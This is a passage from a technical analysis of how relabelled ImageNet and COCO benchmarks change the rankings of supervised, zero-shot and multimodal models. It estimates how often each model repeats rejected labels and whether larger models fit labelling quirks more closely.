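| DINOv3, nearest neighbours | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 | 5 → 7 | 35.87% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 | 6 → 4 | 42.96% |
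| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 | 7 → 6 | 43.68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 8 → 8 | 46.11% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 9 → 9 | 45.71% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 | 10 → 10 | 45.93% |

The four models that use ImageNet's training labels gain at most 1.2 points. The SigLIP models gain two to three, and the chatbots five to six. EVA-02 is still the best model overall by a wide margin, but it is ten points behind GPT-5.4 on the images in the last column. That column favours any model that disagrees with the original labels, because it contains only images whose original label counts as wrong.

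Both SigLIP 2 models overtake EfficientNetV2 on the new labels. The smaller one leads by only 0.20 points, or about 96 images, and the labels are still changing. The data page for an earlier release, *ReImageNet*, lists 4.7% of the images as having no valid class, compared with 3.8% in the August paper, a difference of more than 400 images. SigLIP 2 g's lead of 0.76 points is less likely to be reversed by further changes. It was 0.33 points behind on the original labels, so it gained 1.1 points relative to EfficientNetV2 when the labels changed.

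### How often each model repeats a rejected label

The earlier relabelling, of 625 classes, allows a more direct measurement. For each model, Kisel and colleagues report the original accuracy $a$ and the share $b$ of images that the model gets right under both sets of labels. The difference $a - b$ is the share it gets right only under the original labels.

All of those images have a rejected label. Where the annotators kept the original label, a model that matches it is right under both sets. Where they found no valid class, Kisel and colleagues count every answer as correct, so those images can't contribute to the difference either. There are 31,250 images in the 625 classes, and 2,972 of them have a rejected label, so

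$$\text{repeat rate} = \frac{(a-b) \times 31{,}250}{2{,}972}$$

For EVA-02, $a$ is 90.13% and $b$ is 84.37%. The difference is 1,800 images, or 61% of the rejected labels.

The accuracies on the rejected-label images then show what each model did on the rest. The last column of this table leaves out the answers that match neither set of labels, and gives the share of the remaining answers that repeat the original label:

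| Model | Repeats the rejected label | Gives an accepted new label | Neither | Repeats among the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 68% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 66% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 55% | 28% | 17% | 66% |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbours | 54% | 28% | 18% | 65% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 48% | 34% | 18% | 58% |
| SigLIP 2 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 56% |
| DINOv3, class names only | 44% | 36% | 20% | 55% |
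| SigLIP | 43% | 37% | 19% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% | 24% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% | 31% | 44% |
| InternVL3.5 | 29% | 40% | 31% | 42% |

The four models with access to ImageNet's labels have the highest figures in both the first and the last column. Within that group, the first column rises from 54% to 61%, mostly because the best models make fewer outright mistakes, so the rise is weak evidence that they learned more quirks. When EVA-02 gives one of the two candidate answers, it chooses the rejected label 68% of the time, compared with 66% for EfficientNetV2. With about 2,500 answers from each model, a two-point difference is close to what chance could produce.

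EfficientNet-L2's repeat rate lies between those of the other two supervised models. This is a little surprising, because Noisy Student training is meant to make a model robust to label noise. But a method that averages out random mistakes wouldn't necessarily remove regular ones.

### Why zero-shot models repeat them too

SigLIP 2 g repeats almost half of the rejected labels, even though it wasn't trained for the task on ImageNet's labels. So the 61% that EVA-02 repeats can't all be learned quirks. A zero-shot model's rate is a baseline for how many of these labels a model would repeat without that training.

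Some repeats are ordinary confusion between similar classes, such as minks and weasels. In others, the original label was right and the annotators were wrong. When they rechecked these images, they rejected about a quarter of their own single-label replacements.

An experiment by Kisel and colleagues shows that many of the rejected labels are plausible. They gave GPT-4o four options: the original label, the new label and two random classes. On images with a single replacement label, GPT-4o chose the new label 52% of the time, about as often as the original. There were only 36 such images, but the result agrees with the even split in the table above.

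Zero-shot models may also have been exposed to ImageNet's labels indirectly. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *SigLIP 2* that DFN, a rival zero-shot model, was trained on web data selected by a network fine-tuned on ImageNet. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's training data. The SigLIP models chose among class names that researchers had rewritten to fit ImageNet's pictures, which gave the models some information about the labelling. Any such exposure raises the zero-shot baseline and makes the effect of training on the labels look smaller than it is.

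Some of the quirks may come from the text that accompanies images on the web. ImageNet's pictures came from search engines, which found them largely through the surrounding text. SigLIP 2 trained on 10 billion web images with their alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. If a photograph turned up in a search for "pickelhaube" because its caption contained the word, a model that learns from captions would also tend to name the helmet. None of these studies tests this explanation, but it would account for quirks that supervised and zero-shot models share.

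### What exposure to the labels is worth

In the 625 classes, EVA-02 gains 5.76 points of accuracy on the original labels by repeating labels that re-annotators rejected. SigLIP 2 g gains 4.53 points this way, 1.2 fewer than EVA-02. GPT-4o gains 2.2 points fewer than EVA-02, and Qwen3-VL gains 2.9 fewer.

The larger figures are misleading because more of the chatbots' answers match neither label, leaving fewer that could repeat the rejected one. A fairer comparison takes EVA-02's 2,640 answers that match either label and splits them in the baseline model's proportions. SigLIP 2 g repeats the rejected label in 58% of such answers. At that rate, EVA-02 would have repeated about 1,530 rejected labels instead of 1,800, so its excess is 0.9 points. With GPT-4o's even split, the excess is 1.5 points.

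Comparing EfficientNetV2 with SigLIP 2 g on all 1,000 classes gives a similar answer. Their accuracies on the original labels are almost the same, so differences in skill should matter less. When the labels change, EfficientNetV2, the supervised model, loses 1.1 points relative to SigLIP 2 g, and the two swap places.

EVA-02 is harder to match because no zero-shot model comes close to its accuracy. Among the three SigLIP models, the gain from the new labels falls by about 0.4 points for each extra point of original accuracy. If that trend continued up to EVA-02's 91.33%, a zero-shot model at that level would gain about 0.4 points, compared with EVA-02's 0.05, so the excess would be only 0.4 points. But this estimate deserves little weight, because it extrapolates a trend seen over less than two points of accuracy by another four and a half.

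These figures leave out the images with no valid class, where EVA-02 also matches many original labels. Its lead over GPT-5.4 in matching original labels is about 16 points wider on those images than on the others. They make up 3.8% of the validation set, so including them would widen the overall lead by at most 0.6 points.

Training on ImageNet's labels therefore seems to add about one point of original accuracy that doesn't reflect better recognition, though the numbers are consistent with anything from half a point to two points. The estimate comes from comparing kinds of model, and most of that point was already present in EfficientNetV2. Original accuracy on the 625 classes rose by 4.85 points between EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, and 0.55 points of that rise came from EVA-02 repeating rejected labels more often.

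### Comparing models by size

Size does not appear to be the main cause, because the largest models do not repeat the most rejected labels. EVA-02 repeats the most, and it has 304 million parameters (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *EVA-02*). SigLIP 2 g has a billion in its image encoder alone and repeats 48%. The nearest-neighbour DINOv3, with seven billion, repeats 54%, and Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion, repeats 30%.

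The comparison with Qwen3-VL is weaker evidence about size than it first appears, because most of the model's parameters belong to a language model. According to Kisel and colleagues, its image encoder, a SigLIP 2 model, has only 400 million. Qwen3-VL also names objects in its own words, and converting those answers to ImageNet's classes introduces errors. Still, the standard SigLIP 2 model, whose encoder has the same design, repeats 46% of the rejected labels, so adding a very large language model clearly didn't increase the repeats.

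One version of the image encoder DINOv3 compares a picture with class names, and another looks up the labels of similar training images. The repeat rate is 44% for the first version and 54% for the second, and the share of repeats among the two candidate answers is 55% for the first and 65% for the second. The second version is also much larger, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the labels. But its 65% share is almost the same as the 66% for EfficientNetV2 and EfficientNet-L2, and EVA-02, which has a small fraction of the larger DINOv3 version's parameters, is at 68%.

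The models' mistakes group in the same way. Kisel and colleagues compared the models by their accuracy on each class, using only images with one label. The supervised models and the nearest-neighbour DINOv3 form one tight cluster. The class-name DINOv3 is in another cluster with the SigLIP models, and the chatbots don't closely resemble either group. The two versions of DINOv3 therefore fail on different classes, depending on whether they use ImageNet's labels. Models that use those labels fail on the same classes even when their sizes are very different.

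Parameter count is a poor predictor even of accuracy on the original labels. The small version of Fang and colleagues' EVA-02 has 22 million parameters and scores 85.8%, which is higher than NASNet-large, a model with four times as many parameters.

### Growth within the SigLIP 2 family

Comparisons across families mix size with differences in design and data. SigLIP 2 comes in four sizes with mostly the same training, although the smallest had an extra stage in which a larger model selected its examples. None of them trained for the task on ImageNet's labels. Tschannen and colleagues report these accuracies for images of 384 by 384 pixels. ObjectNet is a set of newly collected photographs, designed to avoid some of the biases of older test sets:

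| Image encoder | Parameters | Original accuracy | ReaL accuracy | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 86 million | 80.6% | 86.2% | 77.1% |
| L | 303 million | 83.1% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| So400m | 400 million | 84.1% | 88.1% | 85.8% |
| g | 1 billion | 85.0% | 88.5% | 88.0% |

From the smallest model to the largest, original accuracy rises by 4.4 points and ReaL accuracy by 2.3, a slope of 0.52. Beyer and colleagues found almost the same slope, 0.51, for the stronger half of their models, and took the low value as a sign that models had learned ImageNet's labelling quirks. The models here have about the same slope even though they had no direct access to the labels.

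The same thing happens on ReImageNet. From SigLIP 2 to SigLIP 2 g, original accuracy rises by 0.92 points and corrected accuracy by 0.56, a slope of 0.61, compared with 0.57 from EfficientNet-L2 to EVA-02.

A model also doesn't need to be larger for its original accuracy to rise more than its corrected accuracy. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 have the same number of parameters in their image encoders, and the newer training method raises original accuracy by 0.95 points and corrected accuracy by 0.57. Increasing the So400m encoder's input resolution from 256 to 512 pixels adds 0.9 points on the original labels and 0.4 on ReaL. Improvements to zero-shot models, whatever their source, seem to raise original accuracy more than corrected accuracy.

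Better zero-shot models also repeat more rejected labels. SigLIP repeats 43% of them, SigLIP 2 46%, and SigLIP 2 g 48%. The increase from SigLIP 2 to SigLIP 2 g is only about 50 images, but it accounts for a fifth of the larger model's gain on the original labels. Repeats accounted for a ninth of the gain from EfficientNetV2 to EVA-02.

The shrinking gains are therefore weaker evidence that larger models learn labelling quirks. Relabelling mistakes could produce the same slope, because a better model recognises more of the difficult objects whose correct labels non-experts rejected. Results on ObjectNet give this explanation some support. The largest SigLIP 2 model beats the smallest by 10.9 points there, more than twice its lead on the original ImageNet labels. Harder pictures can't explain the wider gap, because the largest model scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. But ObjectNet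 covers fewer classes and may test skills that ImageNet hardly tests. The slope could also arise if the training captions share ImageNet's labelling habits and larger models learn those habits more thoroughly.

Gains shrink for both supervised and zero-shot models, so the evidence for quirks learned from ImageNet's own labels is the difference in level between the two groups.

### Expert labels for the weasel family

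Annotators' mistakes could also explain part of the difference in level. The expert's labels for 159 weasel-family pictures are largely free of such mistakes. EVA-02's poor result on these pictures is typical of models that use ImageNet's labels.

Kisel and colleagues found that, on the 47 pictures whose label the expert changed, the three supervised models and the nearest-neighbour DINOv3 got 55% to 62% right. The four zero-shot models (the three SigLIP models and the class-name DINOv3) got 74% to 89%. On the 112 pictures whose labels the expert confirmed, all eight scored between 88% and 93%.

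Most of the difference comes from ferrets. The percentages imply that 65 of the pictures show domestic ferrets, and that ImageNet had put 40 of them in the ferret class and 25 in the other three. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 each recognised 39 of the 65, one fewer than ImageNet had put in the ferret class. The SigLIP models recognised between 59 and 62, and GPT-4o recognised all 65.

The corrected class name, "domestic ferret", may account for part of this difference. The larger SigLIP 2 model got 42 of the changed labels right, and the smaller one got 40. There are too few pictures to conclude much about the effect of size, but there is no sign that the larger model repeats more of ImageNet's mistakes.

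### Did the annotators' suggestions favour zero-shot models?

The ReImageNet annotators could see which classes OpenCLIP rated most likely while labelling. OpenCLIP learned from captioned pictures, as SigLIP did, so the new labels might favour models of that type.

Label suggestions, and the selection of images that often goes with them, can affect the gap between models' scores. On the 1,398 images in Northcutt and colleagues' relabelling that have a single replacement label, GPT-5.4 scores 57.3% and EVA-02 scores 56.3%. The suggestions for those labels came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ReImageNet's comparable images, GPT-5.4 leads EVA-02 by ten points.

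ReaL's suggestions also came from models trained on ImageNet's labels, and it covers nearly the whole validation set, so it allows a better test. EVA-02's lead over the chatbots was much the same under ReaL as under ReImageNet. Here is its lead over SigLIP 2 g:

| New labels | EVA-02's lead over SigLIP 2 g, original labels | Lead under the new labels | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReImageNet | 4.6 points | 2.4 | 52% |
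| ReaL | 5.7 | 2.9 | 50% |

The ReaL row takes EVA-02's scores from Volkov and colleagues and SigLIP 2's from Tschannen and colleagues. The two papers used different class names, so the two original leads differ, but the lead halves in both cases.

The chatbots' results also count against a strong bias. If the annotators had followed OpenCLIP closely, its nearest relatives, the SigLIP models, should do best on the rejected labels. But on rejected labels with a single replacement, the SigLIP models score about 43% and the chatbots about 46%, even though the chatbots are more than ten points worse overall.

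The annotators' unfinished second pass uses suggestions from multimodal language models, which could favour those models in future releases. There is little sign of this so far. Between the 625-class relabelling and the full one, accuracy on images whose original label was rejected and replaced by a single new one rose by 7.8 points for Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, and by 8.8 for EVA-02. However, the added classes are mostly wildlife, so the two relabellings don't cover the same mix of pictures.

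### Does the permissive scoring explain the gains?

Some of the chatbots' gain comes from pictures whose original labels were correct, because multi-label scoring also gives credit for naming the desk in a picture labelled "monitor".

The gain from relabelling can be split into three parts, using the same accounting as before. Two add to it: naming another valid object where the original label stands, and giving an accepted label where the original one was rejected. Repeating a rejected label subtracts from it. This table applies the repeat rates from the 625 classes to all 1,000, so its first and third rows are approximate. The figures are percentage points:

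| Part of the gain | Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 g | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names another valid object | +4.8 | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Gives an accepted new label | +3.9 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| Repeats a rejected label | −2.6 | −4.1 | −5.2 |
| Total gain, before rounding | +6.09 | +2.25 | +0.05 |

Permissive scoring matters most for the chatbot, Qwen3-VL, which gains six points more than EVA-02. About two fifths of that difference comes from naming other valid objects. For SigLIP 2 g, about a quarter of the difference from EVA-02 comes from naming other valid objects, and half comes from repeating fewer rejected labels.

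The swaps in the middle of the ranking remain under a stricter test that uses only the 31,448 images with one new label, where a model gets no credit for naming a different object. On these images, SigLIP 2 g scores 89.7%, SigLIP 2 scores 89.1% and EfficientNetV2 scores 88.8%. EVA-02 is still first with 91.5%.

EVA-02 no longer ranks first when each picture is cropped to contain a single labelled object. Volkov and colleagues expanded the box around each object in every direction until it would have touched another box, and left out objects whose boxes already overlapped. This produced 38,628 crops, which covered 82% of the original picture on average. SigLIP 2 g classified 78.9% of them correctly, SigLIP 2 78.0% and EVA-02 77.8%.

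The single-object crops show that EVA-02 relies more on context than SigLIP 2 does. That reliance may come partly from knowing which object ImageNet tends to label, which would contribute to EVA-02's lead on whole pictures, but it could have other causes too. Cropped pictures are unfamiliar to supervised models, as Volkov and colleagues point out. When they cut tightly around each object, with no expansion, EVA-02 fell by 33.5 points to 58.0%, well below EfficientNetV2's 63.7%. Labelling quirks would not explain such a large difference between two supervised models. The random cropping common in training may also teach a model to guess an object's label from its surroundings.

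### Models that could separate the two causes

In all the comparisons between supervised and zero-shot models, the models differ in training data and method as well as in exposure to labels. Fang and colleagues have built two models from the 304-million-parameter EVA-02 network that would avoid most of this problem. One was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels and scores 90.0%, while the other is a zero-shot model and scores 80.4%. Testing both on ReImageNet would compare models that differ in exposure to the labels but have image encoders of the same size.

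Some models of the same size received different amounts of labelled training. Before the final training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some versions also trained on the labels of the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images. For the 304-million-parameter model, this extra stage added 0.4 points on the validation images but only 0.1 on ImageNet-V2. For the 86-million-parameter model, it added 0.3 points on both. These differences are too small to interpret, and ImageNet-V2 probably shares the old labelling quirks.

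EVA-02 also comes in four sizes, from 6 million to 304 million parameters, but Volkov and colleagues tested only the largest. The three smaller models share their pre-training images, and all four were trained on ImageNet's labels. If capacity makes supervised models repeat more rejected labels, the larger EVA-02 models should repeat more of them than the smaller ones, after accounting for the share of "neither" answers.

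## Whether the pattern appears in object detection and segmentation

Models trained on COCO, the standard benchmark for locating objects in pictures, pick up its labelling quirks. However, correcting the labels widens the larger models' lead on COCO but narrows it on ImageNet. COCO has a better set of scores for comparing model sizes than ReImageNet, which still lacks scores for several sizes of one supervised design, or Northcutt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, which depends on 18 images.

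### Boxes, outlines and average precision

COCO ("Common Objects in Context") has about 123,000 labelled photographs of everyday scenes. In *object detection*, a model draws a box around every object from 80 classes and names its class. In *instance segmentation*, it also marks the pixels each object covers (its *mask*). Researchers usually test models on COCO's 5,000 validation images.

A predicted box or mask rarely matches the label exactly, so the score depends on how much the two overlap. For a prediction $P$ and a label $G$, the measure is *intersection over union*:

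$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } P \cap G}{\text{area of } P \cup G}$$

The same offset between two boxes lowers IoU much more for small objects than for large ones. Two square boxes offset by 10 pixels along one axis have an IoU of 0.82 if they are 100 pixels wide, but only 0.33 if they are 20 pixels wide.

Evaluators rank a model's predictions by the confidence it gives each one, from highest to lowest. After each prediction, they compute *precision* (the share of predictions so far that match a label) and *recall* (the share of labelled objects found so far). *Average precision*, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. COCO's main score averages AP over the 80 classes and over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95.

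Bad labels can lower a good model's score in two ways. If it finds an object that the annotators missed, the detection counts as a false alarm. If it draws a more accurate outline than the annotators did, its overlap with their outline may fall below the stricter thresholds.

### COCO's labelling quirks

COCO's annotators named the classes in each picture, clicked on up to ten objects of each class, and then traced every object by clicking points around its edge. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of the resulting masks and found these recurring faults:

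| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Coarse outlines | straight lines between the clicked points cut across curves |
| No holes | the mask fills in the handles of scissors |
| Inconsistent overlaps | some television masks include the figurines in front, others go around them |
| Missing objects | some apples and doughnuts have no label |
| Grouped objects | one mask covers several bananas |
| Duplicates | an armchair has one mask as "chair" and another as "couch" |

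A model can learn only those faults that follow a pattern. The drawing tool couldn't make holes, so the labels for scissors always include the space inside the handles, and a model that fills in that space will score better. Exactly where an annotator's outline cuts across a corner of an object is closer to chance, so it is harder to learn.

Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, compared COCO with LVIS, a separate and more careful set of labels for the same images. COCO's masks typically had 42% as many points as the matching LVIS masks. In the classes that LVIS's annotators had checked, COCO's labels missed 24.6% of the objects.

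### Fifty detectors under refined masks

Singh and colleagues corrected the masks using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the object a user points to, and called the result COCO-ReM. For each COCO mask, they gave SAM a box and a few points, repeated this ten times and took a majority vote on every pixel. They then checked every validation mask by eye and redid about 900 by hand. They also added 6,135 objects from LVIS and 1,056 that models trained on LVIS had found, and removed duplicates. These changes raised the number of labelled objects from 36,781 to 40,689.

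They rescored 50 public models, all trained on the old masks, and every one scored higher on the new ones. The weakest rose from 37.1 to 39.1 and the strongest from 52.0 to 59.7. The gap between them grew from 14.9 points to 20.6, the reverse of what ReaL showed for the best ImageNet models.

Their appendix lists several designs in more than one size. The two models in each pair share a design and trained for the same number of epochs, except that the base ViTDet trained for 100 epochs and the huge one for 75. The figures are AP points for masks:

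| Smaller → larger version | Larger model's lead, old masks | Lead, refined masks |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 → ResNet-101 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Cascade ConvNeXt, tiny → base | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Cascade MViTv2, tiny → base | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Mask2Former with Swin, tiny → base | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Cascade ViTDet, base → huge | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Some of this growth in the huge model's lead comes from the higher scale of the new scores. The base ViTDet's score rose by 10%, and if the huge version's had risen by the same percentage, its lead would have been 4.7 points. The rest seems to come from the huge model's more accurate outlines, since its lead at the strictest threshold grew from 0.4 points to 2.7. COCO's coarse outlines had apparently hidden how much better the larger model was at tracing edges.

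The biggest changes in rank depended on model design. *Region-based* models such as ViTDet draw a box and then fill in a mask inside it. *Query-based* models such as Mask2Former use the whole image to turn each of a fixed set of learned vectors into a mask. Query-based models gained more from the switch to the new masks. The large Mask2Former trailed the large Cascade ViTDet by 0.3 points on the old masks but led by 1.0 on the new ones.

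A smaller model can overtake a larger one after re-annotation. Mask2Former with the tiny Swin network was 0.8 points behind Cascade ConvNeXt with a base-size network on the original labels, and 0.9 points ahead on the new ones. Its small size isn't the reason, because larger versions of Mask2Former did even better.

SAM drew most of the new outlines, so COCO-ReM may favour models whose masks resemble SAM's. Singh and colleagues found Mask2Former's masks visibly sharper than ViTDet's, which suggests that the preference isn't only an artefact. Still, SAM's outlines accounted for the entire increase in scores. Across four strong models, changing only the outlines raised average AP from 49.6 to 57.3, but it fell to 55.5 after the team added the missing objects and corrected the remaining labels.

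### Better training labels and closer fit to old ones

Singh and colleagues also trained two base-size ViTDet models on refined masks. They report in the abstract that these models scored higher than larger versions trained on the old masks, but in the results section they call them only "competitive with" a ViTDet about three times the size. On the refined masks, the base Cascade ViTDet trained on old labels scores 4.0 points below the large one, so even matching the larger model would be a substantial gain from better labels.

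It would be easy to read this as support for Northcutt and colleagues' view of small models, but it concerns something else. Let $S(m, T, E)$ be the score of model $m$ after training on labels $T$ and testing on labels $E$. Better training labels make up for size if

$$S(\text{small}, \text{new}, \text{new}) \geq S(\text{large}, \text{old}, \text{new})$$

If larger models fit the old labels more closely, by contrast, their lead should shrink when only the test labels change:

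$$S(\text{large}, \text{old}, \text{old}) - S(\text{small}, \text{old}, \text{old}) > S(\text{large}, \text{old}, \text{new}) - S(\text{small}, \text{old}, \text{new})$$

The ViTDet training experiment supports the claim that better labels can make up for smaller model size, much as filtered labels helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The results from rescoring 50 models go against the claim that larger models fit labelling quirks more closely. They don't rule it out, because larger models could learn more quirks but improve even more at drawing outlines.

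The training experiment also doesn't show that small models benefit more from clean labels, because Singh and colleagues had the resources to train only the base versions. A large ViTDet trained on refined masks might have performed better again. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), the stronger of two detectors gained more from corrected training labels, although both were an older type that didn't use deep networks.

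Later work adds evidence about training labels but not about model size. Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, used a program to correct COCO's training labels. Five detectors trained on the corrected labels generally did better on four test sets, including two with pictures from outside COCO. The improvement on those two makes it less likely that the detectors had merely learned the program's labelling quirks.

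### Detectors learn the habits of their training labels

Sama-COCO shows labelling habits more clearly. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) describes how up to 500 annotators at a time went through all 123,287 COCO images with the old labels already on the screen. They drew tighter polygons, with nearly twice as many points, and split crowds into individual objects up to a limit that changed during the project. The instruction to ignore objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels introduced a new inconsistency, because some annotators deleted COCO's labels for these objects while others kept them.

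Zimmermann and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 detector on each set of labels and tested it on both. These are its AP scores for masks:

| Training labels | Tested on COCO | Tested on Sama-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| Sama-COCO | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Each version scores a little over two points higher than the other on the labelling style it learned. As with the helmet and uniform labels, this can happen without either set of labels being wrong.

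Kimhi and colleagues found a similar reversal with three networks, using a reference set based largely on LVIS. Models trained on COCO's own masks led by 1.5 to 1.9 points on COCO's validation labels, but trailed by 0.4 to 0.6 on the reference labels. The three networks are of similar size, so the experiment can't show whether larger ones gain more from matching COCO's annotation style.

Models reproduce some of COCO's labelling quirks in their predictions. Singh and colleagues averaged the scores of four strong models for each class and found that 11 of the 80 classes scored lower on the refined masks than on the originals. The models filled in the handles of scissors and included the dishes in their masks of dining tables, as COCO's annotators had done.

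*Segment Anything* (2023) nearly separates the effect of labelling quirks from that of model size, because it compares two systems whose image encoders are the same size. It gave SAM the boxes drawn by the huge ViTDet, so the systems differed only in their masks. On COCO, ViTDet, which had trained on that dataset, scored 51.0 and SAM scored 46.5. With the more careful LVIS labels, and a ViTDet trained on those, the gap was only 1.9 points. Yet human raters preferred SAM's masks for LVIS objects. The paper suggests that ViTDet had learned the biases of its training masks, which SAM had never seen. The explanation is therefore exposure to the labels rather than size, as it seems to be on ImageNet.

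Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks may fit the bias in COCO's outlines more closely as they grow, but they tested only one size. They also scored each of the two sets of human labels as if it were a model's predictions, with the other set as ground truth. The human boxes got only 47.0 and 48.3 AP. Some detectors score higher, and Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. The comparison is unfair to the humans because their labels have no confidence scores. A model can gain recall with little penalty by adding doubtful detections at the bottom of its ranking, while a fixed set of labels that is 70% precise and finds 70% of the objects gets only about 49 AP.

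### Four benchmarks with more complete labels

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* is the most recent check, from September 2026. Annotators spent about 5,000 paid hours relabelling COCO's validation images, the older Pascal VOC collection, and two sets of street scenes, Cityscapes and KITTI. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a given class that the others had missed. Two more drew or corrected each box, and at least 11 voted on what it contained.

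Re-annotation increased the number of labelled objects in COCO's validation set from 36,781 to 51,487, many of them small or partly hidden. The new total is about 11,000 higher than COCO-ReM's, so how complete a set of labels looks depends on how thoroughly people searched. Only 254 of the original COCO labels, or 0.7%, had the wrong class. The kind of mistake behind ResNet-18's rise on ImageNet is therefore rare in COCO, and no one has reported a comparable reversal.

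The researchers rescored six detectors on boxes. Three had trained on each benchmark's own labels. The other three are *open-vocabulary* models, which find objects from class names, much as zero-shot classifiers do. These are the results on COCO:

| Detector | Type | Original labels | New labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | open-vocabulary | 56.9 | 52.1 | 1 → 1 |
| RT-DETR-L | fine-tuned | 52.4 | 47.2 | 2 → 3 |
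| YOLOv8-L | fine-tuned | 51.7 | 47.8 | 3 → 2 |
| Faster R-CNN | fine-tuned | 47.1 | 43.1 | 4 → 5 |
| YOLO-World | open-vocabulary | 44.5 | 43.8 | 5 → 4 |
| OWL-ViT | open-vocabulary | 28.7 | 28.6 | 6 → 6 |

Scores fell on this benchmark but rose on COCO-ReM because most of the added objects are hard to find and sharper outlines matter little for boxes. The models' ranking barely changed. The fine-tuned models lost 4.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the open-vocabulary ones, and the difference is in the same direction on the other three benchmarks. This resembles the contrast between supervised and zero-shot models on ImageNet, though Grounding DINO's large loss on COCO doesn't fit that pattern well.

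The largest change was on KITTI. RT-DETR-L's score fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO's rose from 29.2 to 39.4, moving it from fourth place to first. But KITTI's original labels mark some regions as "don't care", and the new labels include the objects inside them. The fine-tuned models had probably learned to ignore such objects, so much of their drop reflects a change in the task.

None of the six designs appears in more than one size, so these results can't show whether larger detectors lose more.

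### Gains that don't carry over to other datasets

The best evidence for a size effect in detection comes from new images. *Roboflow100-VL* (2025) tested detectors on a collection of datasets that includes aerial, medical and industrial images. Increasing a model's size helped less on these datasets than on COCO. YOLOv11 is newer than YOLOv8 and beats it on COCO, but it did no better on these datasets at any of three sizes. The researchers suggest that newer YOLO models may be overfitting to COCO.

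That overfitting needn't involve labelling quirks. *RF-DETR* (2025) argues that researchers have tailored detector designs and training schedules to COCO, which could produce the same result even with perfect labels. Many of the datasets in the new collection are also much smaller than COCO, and a large model may need more training pictures before its size helps. On COCO's own pictures with new labels, the larger models keep their full advantage.
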